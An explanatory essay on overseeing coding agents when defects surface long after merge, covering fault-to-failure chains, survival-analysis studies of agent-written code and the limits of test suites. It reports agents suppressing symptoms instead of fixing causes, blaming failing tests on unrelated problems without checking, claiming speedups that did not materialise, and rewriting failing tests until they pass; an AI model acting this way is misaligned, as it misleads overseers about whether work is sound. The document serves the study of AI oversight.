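# Overseeing coding agents when failures appear long after and far from their causes

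## What does it mean for a failure to be far from its cause?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and submits changes to a program with little step-by-step direction from a person. Given a bug report, it typically searches the code for the relevant files, tries to reproduce the problem, makes an edit, runs the tests and repeats the process if they fail. How closely a person watches varies a lot. *Agentic Much* (2026), a study of agent use on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes a range from a developer who approves every action to an agent that takes a bug report and returns a complete pull request (a proposed change awaiting acceptance).

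To accept a proposed change, a team usually runs automated tests on it, has somebody review it, and merges it into the shared code. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cites GitHub figures showing that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the site's pull requests in September 2026, or about 110 million, up from 17% in March. These figures count proposals rather than merges, but people still have a great deal of code to judge.

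Reviewers facing a large volume of agent-written code may rely on outcome signals, meaning evidence from what the program does (tests, crashes, logs, traces) rather than from reading the code. These signals work well when a mistake shows up at once, near the place where the agent made it. They work less well when the program runs normally for weeks and then fails in a part of the code that the agent never touched. Agents can cause such failures without bad intent, and human programmers have long caused them too.

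### From defect to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard account of how a failure comes to be far from its cause. It describes a chain of fault, error and failure, or in plainer terms, defect, wrong state and failure. The defect is the mistake in the code. The wrong state is an incorrect value or condition that the defect produces while the program runs. The failure, or symptom, is the first visible misbehaviour, such as a crash, a wrong output or a failed test.

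A defect does nothing until an input or condition triggers it. Even then, the resulting wrong state may cause no failure, because the program never uses the bad value or overwrites it with a good one in time. When a bad value does spread, one component passes its wrong result to another that relies on it, and the second computes a wrong result in turn. Avižienis and colleagues add that most defects left in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that only a rare combination of internal state and outside requests triggers them. That makes sense, since people find the consistent ones early and fix them.

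In an invented case, a wholesaler gives some customers a standing discount. The pricing code looks up the discount in a database for every order, which is slow. A coding agent asked to speed this up adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each customer's discount where the pricing code can reach it quickly. The agent writes code to fill the cache but none to clear an entry when staff withdraw a discount. The tests pass because none of them withdraws a discount, and the team merges the change on day 0.

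For forty days every price the program computes is correct. On day 40 an account manager withdraws a customer's 10% discount, the first withdrawal since the merge. The database now holds no discount for that customer, but the cache still holds 10%, and this stale entry is the first wrong state. The customer keeps ordering on account, and the pricing code stores each new order at too low a price. Nobody looks at those prices until the invoice. On day 70 the invoicing module adds up the customer's orders, checks the total against the discount in the database, finds a mismatch and stops with an error.

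### Three gaps

There are three separate senses in which the day-70 error is far from the agent's mistake.

Dormancy is the time from the merge of a defect to its first failure, here 70 days. Run-time latency is the time from the first wrong state to the failure, here 30 days, though in other programs it might be a few thousand instructions. Code distance is how far apart the defect and the failure are in the program, measured in calls, files or services. Here the defect is in the pricing module and the failure is in the invoicing module. No function call connects them, only a number that the pricing code wrote into an order record. Avižienis and colleagues use "dormant" more narrowly, for a defect that has not yet produced any wrong state, so by their definition the cache defect is dormant for only 40 days. Counting up to the failure is more useful because no one watching the program from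 outside could have seen anything change on day 40.

The gaps can change independently, and different measures shrink them. If the invoicing check ran every night instead of once a month, run-time latency would fall to about a day and dormancy to about 41 days, but the error would still appear in the invoicing module. If the pricing code compared the cache with the database on each order, the failure would appear beside the defect and within hours of the first wrong state, but still about 40 days after the merge. Only an earlier withdrawal, either real or in a test, could shorten those 40 days.

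The stack trace, the obvious thing to look at on day 70, lists only invoicing code. It shows the function calls still unfinished at the moment of the crash, which are the monthly job, the function it called to build an invoice, and the function that one called to check the total. The pricing function that read the stale discount isn't listed because it finished its work on each order days or weeks earlier. The defect is also harder to find because, although every line the agent wrote does what the agent meant it to do, a line is missing from the code that handles withdrawals, which the agent may never have opened.

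Programmers complained about distant failures long before coding agents existed. In 1992, the researcher Marc Eisenstadt asked people on electronic bulletin boards for their worst experiences with bugs in large programs, and collected 59 stories. His article *"My hairiest bug" war stories* (1997) named the "cause/effect chasm", in which the symptom is far from the root cause in space or time. It was the most common reason in his tally for why a bug had been hard to find, at 15 of 51. Because volunteers chose their worst stories, the figure doesn't show how common distant failures are among bugs in general, but it is decent evidence about what makes the worst bugs hard to find.

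One of Eisenstadt's informants had a simulation that crashed only after about 45,000 passes through its main loop. A counter had grown past the largest number its type could hold and wrapped round to a negative one. The program then used that number as an array index, overwrote memory that belonged to something else, and crashed several passes later. Each run took three hours to reach the crash, and the tools that could have caught the bad write slowed the program at least tenfold, so each attempt with them would have taken at least thirty hours. When a failure appears long after its cause, every experiment to find the cause may require repeating the whole wait.

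Another informant's program worked properly only on Wednesdays. It had set aside eight bytes for the name of the weekday, but the system routine wrote twelve. The extra four bytes overwrote a stored letter "y" that the program compared with the user's answers. On six days of the week, they replaced the letter with a blank. On Wednesdays, they replaced it with another "y", the ninth letter of "Wednesday". This bug involved hardly any latency, but the code distance made it hard to find. A programmer who sees a program mishandle a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to start by reading the code that fetches the date.

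### What to ask of a signal

The error on day 70 is very good evidence that something is wrong, but it helps very little in identifying what. It helps to judge any signal an overseer might use separately on whether it shows that something is wrong, whether it points to the root cause, and whether it does so before harm occurs.

The answer to the last question depends on when a signal arrives, regardless of its content. The wholesaler's check runs before the invoices go out, so the customer never receives a wrong bill, although someone has to re-price a month of orders. If the check ran a week after the invoices went out, it would produce the same error message, but the wholesaler would already have undercharged the customer.

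A failure can be easy to detect (the first question) but hard to diagnose (the second), even when the program produces a clear error message. For an experiment on debugging tools, Wang and LaToza (2025), in *How Omniscient Debuggers Impact Debugging Behavior*, planted four defects in a drawing application, each with a different combination of the size of the chasm between cause and failure and the presence or absence of an error message. In one of the four, the program corrupts its state early on, and the user gets an error later, when trying to add an arrow to a library of shapes. The message helps by giving a developer some text to search for, but the search still starts from the failure rather than its cause.

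*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 code repositories containing 4,068 known bugs and asked them to find and fix as many as they could, with no hint of what or where the bugs were. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved 4.7%. On a subset of 684 bugs, agents also received the users' original reports, and the same model resolved 75.3%. So it could fix most of these bugs once someone had pointed out the problem. When the agents received the code, the faulty lines had stood unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the real projects took another 293 days to fix them. A defect can therefore sit in a busy project for more than a year. These figures don't show how long the bugs went unnoticed, since a user may have hit a bug long before anyone fixed it. They also favour long-lived bugs, because the benchmark deliberately picks moments when many bugs coexisted.

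When a user reports a failure, it has already been detected. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a diagnosis then helps an agent fix it. The paper's tool, FORECAST, compares runs of failing tests with runs of passing ones and produces a short list, in order of execution, of the conditions and values that set the failing run apart. Adding this list to the bug report, with no other changes, raised the share of issues resolved with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 from 48.5% to 70.9% across five agents and 300 issues. Reducing the list to code locations alone removed most of the gain, which suggests that the agents needed to know how the program went wrong as well as where to look.

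That is a large effect, but FORECAST needs a test that already reproduces the failure. For the discount cache, nobody can write such a test until they work out that the failure depends on withdrawing a discount, and by then most of the diagnosis is done.

### Why a suppressed symptom can look like a repair

For the purposes of repair, we define the root cause as the defect whose correction stops the failure and others of its kind, as opposed to a place where someone can suppress the symptom. This is narrower than the usual account of causation in debugging, given by Zeller (2003), in which a defect causes a failure if the failure would not have occurred without it. The missing line in the cache code meets Zeller's condition, but so do the account manager's decision to withdraw the discount and the invoicing check itself, because without the check there would have been no error on day 70.

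Even this leaves some room for argument, since one can always ask why the agent left the line out, or why nobody had written down the rule about withdrawals. Eisenstadt avoided this regress by counting as the root cause whatever satisfied the programmer that the search was over. That was reasonable for a survey, but it is a risky rule for an agent, which may stop searching as soon as the error disappears.

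An agent told only to fix the invoicing error could widen the check's tolerance until a 10% mismatch passes, catch the error and carry on, or special-case this one customer. A prompt printed in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) forbids this kind of edit: ignoring exceptions, clamping or defaulting outputs to hide a bad computation, and special-casing the failing example. It tells the agent to work backwards from the symptom to the line where the state first goes wrong and make the change there.

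A subtler option is to have the invoicing module ignore the stored prices and recompute them from the database. The invoices would then be right, and a reviewer might well consider the change sound engineering. But the cache would still be stale, and anything else that relies on it, such as a price quotation or a sales forecast, would still be wrong.

All of these edits pass the existing tests and let the invoicing job finish, so judged by outcomes they look just like the real repair. The real repair is to clear the cache entry when staff withdraw a discount, and then to correct the prices already stored, because fixing the code doesn't fix the bad data it has already produced. The cruder edits also disable the invoicing check, which was the only part of the program that had detected the problem. The next failure will therefore appear later and further from its cause, perhaps as an unexplained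 gap in the annual accounts.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how often agents fix a symptom instead of its cause. The study tested several tools, including OpenAI's general coding agent Codex and the researchers' own agent, Kumushi, on 178 security bugs in C and C++ programs. Every patch went through three automatic checks: replaying the input that had caused the crash, running the project's tests, and twelve hours of fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly mutates the crashing input to look for another crash. Human raters who didn't know which tool had written each patch then examined the Codex and Kumushi patches that had passed all three. They judged 34 of Codex's 153 surviving patches and 23 of Kumushi's 152 to be symptom fixes. Thirteen of Codex's 34 only added a guard where the crash occurred.

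So nearly one in five patches that passed every automatic check left the defect in place. Three graduate students in software security rated the patches for each bug without an answer key, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. But the conditions were fairly favourable, because each bug came with an input that triggered the crash on demand, and nobody has such an input on day 70.

An agent can find the right file and still get the repair wrong. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 19 agents on 500 repair tasks and identified twelve tasks that no agent had solved, though each needed only a small change to a single file. The best agents located the correct file in all twelve. In ten, they misjudged where or how broadly to intervene, often patching the code that used a bad value instead of the code that produced it.

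One of these tasks concerned matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution internally. The bug was that saving a figure stored the doubled value, so each round of saving and loading doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The best agent understood the doubling, but it edited four files of display code to stop it. The correct fix was three lines in the saving code to store the original value. The strongest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.5, which has since been superseded, and newer agents may well get this one right. The agents' patches on these tasks ran and passed the agents' own tests. They failed only because the benchmark has hidden tests that check the behaviour at the level where the project's maintainers eventually fixed it. An agent working on a live project has no such tests, because the maintainers haven't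 found the bug yet.

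## How often do defects in agents' code surface only after merge, and how late?

A benchmark's hidden tests can check an agent's patch immediately, but in a live project, the main way to learn whether a merged change was sound is to see what happens to it later. In 2026, several research groups tracked agents' code and human code over the months after it was merged.

Studies of repository histories measure how soon somebody changed, fixed or undid the code. They don't measure dormancy directly, because a repository's history records edits rather than failures. A fix on day 20 usually means that something failed earlier, or that somebody found the mistake by reading the code. Defects that nobody has noticed yet don't appear in the data.

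### Survival analysis and the hazard ratio

Some of these studies apply survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live under different treatments. The studies measure how long each line of code lasts, from the merge until a later commit (one recorded set of edits) changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when the study ends. Statisticians call these lines censored, because the researchers know only the minimum time they lasted.

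Suppose a study follows 100 lines of code, and programmers change 10 of them in the first month. Another 30 of the 100 were added only a month before the study ended, so their second month wasn't observed. Programmers change 6 of the remaining 60 in month two. Counting 84 survivors out of 100 overstates survival, because it assumes that all 30 newer lines would survive their second month. Excluding them leaves 54 survivors out of 70, or 77%, which understates survival because it ignores that all 30 survived their first month.

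The standard solution, the Kaplan-Meier method, multiplies the survival rates of the separate periods. If 90 of 100 lines survive the first month, and 54 of the 60 still under observation survive the second, the estimated survival rate over both months is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In general, the estimate is the product of (1 − d/n) over all periods, where n is the number of lines under observation at the start of a period and d is the number that programmers change during it.

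Researchers usually compare two groups by reporting a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a line that has survived until today will change today. In an example from *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), 1 in 1,000 surviving human lines changes on a given day. A hazard ratio of 1.5 then means that 1.5 in 1,000 surviving agent lines change that day, and a ratio of 0.8 means that 0.8 in 1,000 do. If the 95% confidence interval around the ratio includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

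Programmers rewrite good code to add features, so a change to a line doesn't necessarily mean the line had a defect. A study of defects has to separate bug fixes from other changes.

### Evidence that agents' code needs more fixes

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines that people and agents added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They attributed a commit to an agent if its author name, email address or signature matched one known to belong to an agent. They sorted each later commit by purpose (bug fix, new feature, reformatting and so on), using keyword rules and, for unclear cases, a language model. Their survival models compared agent lines only with human lines in the same repository.

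Overall, agents' lines of code lasted about as long as human ones, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 (interval 0.85 to 1.45). The agent lines were younger on average and had less time to change, so it would be misleading to simply compare the shares still unchanged at the end of the study, which were 75.8% for agent lines and 65.6% for human lines.

The reasons for the changes differed. Corrective commits, which include bug fixes, security fixes and reverts (commits that undo an earlier one), changed agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate for human lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12). By 180 days after merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. These percentages count lines rather than defects, and a fix can rewrite correct lines along with faulty ones, so 4.0% doesn't mean that one agent line in 25 was wrong.

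Some of the "human" code was probably written with AI help that left no trace, which would tend to shrink the measured gap. Xia and Miller also ran automatic security scanners on each commit, which allows a comparison without waiting for defects to surface. Agents' commits introduced high-severity warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line of source code, though the scanners detect only certain kinds of weakness.

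Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, counted follow-up fixes instead of lines. For each merged pull request in a set of popular GitHub projects, they looked for a later one that merged within 30 days, that their dataset classed as a fix, and that edited at least one of the same files. Such a match is weak evidence by itself, because files that change often get many fixes. So two people judged whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced in a sample of these pairs, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the rest. One of the researchers rechecked a sample of the model's verdicts and agreed with 90% of those that called a pair a direct fix.

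Of 4,505 agent merges, 22.9% had a candidate fix and 4.5% had a verified one. That is about one merge in 22 with a mistake that somebody found, repaired and merged within a month. To compare agents with people, the researchers restricted both groups to the same period, in which 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. (Odds and rates nearly coincide for rare events, and the ratio of rates was 1.59.)

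The two studies used different data and defined trouble differently, but both found that agents' code needed roughly 1.5 times as many fixes as human code. Their agreement lends the figure some support, although the lower bounds of both intervals are only a little above 1.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that the agent that had written the original change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, while humans opened 27.4%. So the agent that made a mistake often also decides what counts as repairing it, and may suppress the symptom instead of fixing the cause. But Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of all later commits that changed agents' code, including those that weren't fixes.

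### Does review before merge make a difference?

How agents' code fared varied greatly between projects. For each of 177 projects, Xia and Miller computed a hazard ratio of agent lines against human lines, which they call the agentic maintenance burden. To explain the variation, they tested six features of the projects as predictors. Only the share of pull requests merged without any review was statistically significant, and only barely. Each increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with a burden about 6% higher.

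This is limited evidence for review. The burden counts every change to a line, for any purpose, so the result doesn't show that unreviewed merges contained more defects. All six features together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Teams that skip review may also give agents rougher work, or deliberately merge first drafts and tidy them up later. The estimated burden was higher in projects that changed more test files, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much.

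Within single repositories, however, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that pull requests with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix later. Review presumably doesn't cause the defects. More likely, reviewers have more to say about difficult changes, which also go wrong more often. Consistent with this, pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. An overseer could use the number of commits as a rough warning sign, but neither study shows how many defects a review would have caught.

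### Evidence that points the other way

Other studies from the same year found that agents did as well as people or better. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from popular Python projects, looking for commits that had introduced bugs. The agents' pull requests were about as prone to defects as the human ones or less so, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant, so the result is closer to no difference than to an advantage for agents.

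Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, reported a much larger gap in the agents' favour. They mainly counted agent activity across more than 180 million repositories, but they also made a rough estimate of who introduces defects. For each bug fix by a human, they checked whether an agent had written the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the agents' share of these preceding commits by the agents' share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean that agents' commits were as likely as any others to precede a fix. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

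Those ratios mean that agents' commits precede bug fixes by humans far less often than chance would predict. They may be low partly because they leave out fixes made by agents. Xia and Miller found that agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines, and the ratios would exclude all of these. Agents may also work mostly in files that people rarely fix, which would lower the ratios too.

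Khosravani and Mockus checked their shortcut against the more exact method, which traces each line changed by a fix to the commit that had last touched it. On 357 cases, the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether a human or an agent was responsible. But the shortcut attributed only 2.0% of those cases (about seven) to an agent, and the exact method 1.1% (about four), so the check mostly confirms that the shortcut correctly identifies human mistakes.

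Whether agents' merged code is reverted more often than humans' depends on the agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found revert rates of 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% for humans and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code didn't differ significantly from humans. These rates are probably too high, because the study looked for revert-style messages among later commits to the file that the pull request had changed most, and such a commit may have undone somebody else's work. Khosravani and Mockus counted commits rather than pull requests and put human revert rates at 0.9% to 1.6%.

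Reverts are also a poor measure of distant failures, because developers can't revert a change until they have identified it as the cause. How agents rank can also depend on which outcome is measured. Kraishan's study and the one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues both used AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. Codex had the lowest revert rate in the first study but the highest rate of verified fixes in the second, at 5.5% compared with 3.7% for Devin.

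### How the choice of method decides the verdict

Rahman and colleagues tested how much such disagreements come from the way code is measured rather than from the code itself. They analysed the same 854,139 lines, from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, in 88 ways. Each analysis combined choices a reasonable researcher might make, such as how to follow a line when its file moves, whether to count lines or whole blocks, and whether to compare code across projects or only within them.

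Of the 88 specifications, 44 covered agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot. These agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 specifications, showed no difference in 19 and changed sooner in one. The other 44 covered Devin, to which developers hand over whole tasks. Devin's code lasted longer than human code in one specification, showed no difference in 40 and changed sooner in three.

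Those counts account for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together. A single commit can rewrite hundreds of lines, so hundreds of changes may be little more than one independent piece of evidence. When the researchers treated every line as independent, the confidence interval for Devin's lines became about 50 times too narrow. Of the 22 specifications that compared Devin's code with human code across all projects, 15 then showed Devin's code changing sooner. With the correction, only three did, no more than when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

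A single pull request had a similar effect. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all the lines from Devin in the data, and only 4.8% of the added lines changed during the study. Devin's hazard ratio against human code was 0.90 when each line was counted once, but 1.56 when each block of consecutive lines was counted once, which kept this pull request from dominating. Both ratios are valid, one for the risk that a line changes and the other for the risk that a block does.

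The most relevant test for defects was a re-run of Xia and Miller's analysis of corrective work. The result depended on how commits were labeled as bug fixes. With labels based mainly on keywords, agents' code received less corrective maintenance than human code, with a hazard ratio of 0.68. With labels from language models, it received more, with a hazard ratio of 1.37. Neither result was statistically significant.

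Keyword rules misclassify commits in predictable ways. For example, they labelled a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" as corrective because its title began with "fix", though it restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. On 618 commits that a person had labelled, the rules' agreement with the person scored 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language models scored about 0.7, roughly the same as the agreement between two people.

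This doesn't refute Xia and Miller. Their sorting method scored 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits, so it was probably much better than the keyword rules in the re-run. The more reliable labels also gave a ratio close to theirs. But after Rahman and colleagues corrected for labelling errors, bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed code, whether that code came from supervised agents, Devin or people. Agents' code still seems more likely than not to get modestly more bug fixes than people's, given the verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted. The size of the difference is uncertain and may vary a lot between agents and projects.

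### What a short observation window misses

Known fixes came early in these studies. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes within 30 days arrived in the first week, for agents and humans alike. Xia and Miller found that fixes built up fastest in the first few weeks. These results don't show that most defects surface quickly. The first study's figure covers only fixes within 30 days, so it would be the same even if ten times as many defects surfaced in the second year.

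Survival analysis doesn't remove this limit. It handles lines that leave the study early, but it can't estimate anything beyond the longest follow-up. Which group looks better can also depend on when the study ends. In Rahman and colleagues' main analysis, 88.8% of supervised agents' lines and 90.4% of human lines were still unchanged after 30 days, so the agents looked slightly worse. The curves crossed about 45 to 60 days after merge, and by the end of the study programmers had changed 20.1% of the supervised agents' lines and 25.0% of the human ones. These figures cover changes of all kinds, and the overall difference wasn't statistically significant.

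The studies also count only repairs made in certain places, which matters for defects whose symptoms appear in another part of the program.

| Study | How long it followed the code | Where a later edit had to fall to count |
|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | A file that the original change also edited |
| Kraishan | 90 days | The file that the original change edited most |
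| Rahman and colleagues | 5 to 12 months | The original line |
| Xia and Miller | Up to 13 months | The original line |
| Khosravani and Mockus | No fixed limit | The same file, with no other commit in between |

All of these methods would miss the defect in the wholesaler's discount cache. The first error came on day 70, well after a 30-day study would have ended. The proper repair adds a line to the withdrawal code and changes none of the agent's lines, so a study of line survival would count the merge as a success. Khosravani and Mockus's method would look at whoever last edited the withdrawal code, who had nothing to do with the mistake.

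The best available hint of how long defects can remain in code is still the age of the faulty lines in SWE-sweep, the benchmark by Lieret and colleagues. Those lines had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the fix was another 293 days away. The bugs come from established open-source projects, so these aren't figures for agents' code.

They also measure the age of lines, which can differ from the age of defects. A defect is older than the line's measured age if somebody reformatted the faulty line after writing it, and younger if the line was correct until something around it changed.

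Even so, 481 days is long compared with the windows in the table. A study that lasts 30 or 180 days can't detect defects that take a year to surface, whether people or agents wrote the code. Xia and Miller began in May 2025 because they saw agents' contributions start to rise noticeably then. When their study ended, the oldest agent-written lines they had followed were about 13 months old, about three months younger than the median faulty line in SWE-sweep.

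## What can a passing test suite miss?

Tests run before the merge, so nobody has to wait months for their result. A failure then is about as good a signal as an overseer can get, because the change is minutes old, nothing else depends on it yet, and the defect is probably in or near the lines the agent just wrote. A pass is much harder to interpret. The wholesaler's tests all passed on day 0, when the defect was already in the code.

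### Four conditions for exposing a defect

For a test to expose a defect, it must run the faulty code, the code must produce a wrong state, that state must reach an output, and the test must check the output against the right answer. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) calls the first three steps execution, infection and propagation, and proposes estimating the probability of each from runs of the program. A defect is likely to stay hidden where these estimates are low. The fourth step depends on the test rather than the program, since a test can receive a wrong price and check only that it is positive.

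Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose half of all tests run the faulty code, a tenth of those runs produce a wrong state, a fifth of the wrong states reach an output, and the test checks the affected output half the time. One test then exposes the defect with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The chance that 200 independent tests all miss it is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 0.37, so a suite of that size exposes the defect with probability about 0.63. Reaching 95% would take about 600 tests.

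If any of the four probabilities is zero, the number of tests makes no difference. In the discount cache, the missing line belongs in the code that handles withdrawals, so a test must withdraw a discount to run the faulty code. Before that, it must price an order for the same customer, or the cache will hold nothing that can go stale. Afterward, it must price a second order and compare the result with the full price. A test that withdraws a discount and then checks only the customer's database record would pass, and a reviewer might reasonably take it as proof that withdrawals work.

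### What coverage and mutation testing measure

Coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of the branches in its logic, that the tests run. It measures only the first condition.

A test suite can call a function and still pass when the function does nothing. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents' tests on deliberately broken code, gives an example from paperless-ngx, a document-management program. The benchmark replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with one line that returned zero. GPT-5.4's tests still passed because they used messages that the program had already seen, for which the correct response is to do nothing and return zero. The reference tests used messages that needed some action, such as marking them as read, so they failed on the broken code.

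Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test expects the right answer. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), a study of tests written by language models, attributed 15.6% of the failures it recorded to wrong expected values. A coverage tool may still count the code that such a test ran before failing.

Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes a small deliberate change to the program, such as turning a "less than" into a "greater than", and runs the tests again. The changed program is called a mutant. If a test fails, the mutant is "killed", and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Killing a mutant requires all four conditions, so the score measures the whole chain, though for artificial defects rather than real ones. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends the method especially where one agent writes both the code and the tests, since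 an agent can produce mutants quickly. It also warns that some mutants behave the same as the original program, so no test could kill them.

Mutation testing has a more serious limitation for defects like the one in the cache. A tool deletes existing lines to see whether any test fails, so it can't show that a line is missing. The agent's cache code could have a perfect mutation score while the withdrawal code still lacked the line to clear an entry.

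The method also needs a suite that already passes. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, point out that this excludes tests that expose a bug already in the code. They collected about 101,000 tests from 11 language models for 318 Java methods, each in a buggy and a fixed version. When the models had seen the fixed version and the aim was to catch future mistakes, coverage and mutation scores were useful for comparing models. When the models had seen the buggy version, coverage no longer reliably indicated which tests would find the bug. An overseer judging an agent's new change is in the second situation, because they don't yet know whether the code is correct.

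### When the agent writes the tests too

The figure of 0.63 is based on the assumption that the tests are independent. Suppose all 200 tests share the same assumptions about how people use the program. For four defects in five, those assumptions rule out the input that would trigger the defect, so no test can expose it. For the remaining fifth, each test has a 0.025 chance of exposing the defect. The average is still 0.005 per test, but the suite now exposes about 20% of defects instead of 63%. Adding another thousand tests with the same assumptions would hardly raise that percentage.

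An agent that tests its own code is likely to produce a suite of this kind. If it misreads the request, it can write the same mistake into both the code and the tests, so the tests pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compares this to common-mode failure in engineering, where supposedly separate parts fail together because they share a cause. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the first one's code or notes. Even then, two agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

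*TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system and compiler that an agent wrote, describes errors that cancelled out. The agent's tools mishandled one multiplication instruction, so programs calculated the wrong positions for array elements. The programs stored and read each element at the same wrong position, so everything appeared to work. The defect surfaced only when a program couldn't open its input file because it had misread its command-line arguments, an array that the Linux kernel had filled in.

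Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much the order of work matters. They had five models, mostly small ones, solve short Python tasks, and kept wrong solutions that still passed at least half of the reference tests. When a model wrote its tests before any code, they exposed 25% of the faults. When it wrote them after the faulty code, they exposed 14%. Prompting the model to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Writing tests first is therefore a cheap improvement, but it still left three-quarters of these faults undetected. (The researchers chose the hardest fault to detect for each task, so the rates for ordinary mistakes should be higher.)

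A test can miss a fault even when its input triggers it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models fault-triggering inputs and descriptions of the intended behaviour, but the models' tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults. Most of the remaining difficulty is presumably in working out the correct output.

The same weakness appears in current agents working on whole projects. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Even so, 8.6% of all submissions failed hidden tests, as did 8.3% of those that followed a passing run of the agent's own tests. The published figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without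 a passing run, which is still very close to 8.3%. Some of the failures may be the benchmark's fault, since a model that reviewed them initially flagged about a third as possibly caused by overly strict or ambiguous hidden tests.

In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents built a feature in stages, each on top of the agent's own earlier code. When an agent's last test run passed, 52.7% of stages also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% when it failed. Even when an agent's checks covered every stated requirement, only 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests. The rest often failed because a check expected the wrong result.

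The agents also tended to explain away failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed run, the agent blamed an unrelated or pre-existing problem. It confirmed this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those cases. An overseer could require that check with very little effort. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) addresses a similar problem in test-writing tools, which often rewrite a failing test until it passes. The paper's tool keeps a failing test if the failure looks genuine, and it found real bugs that way.

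### States that short tests never reach

A typical automated test starts with a clean copy of some part of the program, gives it a few records, makes a few calls and discards everything within seconds. This keeps tests fast and easy to repeat, but it also means that cache entries don't get old, tables don't get large and only a few clients connect at once.

A defect that needs one of those quantities to pass a threshold can't cause a wrong state below it. Running more short tests doesn't help, because the quantities start over in each one. Two hundred tests with ten clients each never put 2,000 clients on the system together. Eisenstadt's informant, whose simulation crashed after about 45,000 passes through its main loop, could have run it for 100 passes a thousand times without seeing the crash. Heavy load can also change the order in which threads run, and an ordinary test exposes a thread-timing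 mistake only if the harmful order occurs during that run.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, found defects of this kind in code that agents had written to make programs faster. For 30 merged performance fixes from the AIDev dataset, they ran the old and new code on generated inputs. One fix changed a rate limiter, which restricts how often each client may send requests. Once more than 1,024 clients were active, the new version let through a client that it should have held back. Another fix made a data store crash when a program registered its 32nd type of component. Neither change came with a test that used that many clients or component types.

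The study also tested whether these fixes made anything faster. The researchers timed the old and new versions of each at three workload sizes, running each version twelve times per size. Eighteen of the 30 fixes achieved the speedup the agent had claimed, three were faster but by less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or ran slower. The results depended heavily on workload size. A new search method in a Java library was 9% slower than the old one on the four keys in the agent's own test, but 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys.

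For 28 of the fixes, the accompanying tests could also be run on the old code, and in 17 of those cases they passed. Those tests would therefore have passed even if the optimisation had done nothing. This isn't a fault in itself, since a test of ordinary behaviour should pass both before and after an optimisation. Only two of the 30 fixes came with tests that failed on the old code because of its performance.

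Even a speed test may prove very little. In another fix, for the build tool rsbuild, Copilot added a test that required a function to process 100 paths within 100 milliseconds. The old version took about 41 microseconds, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

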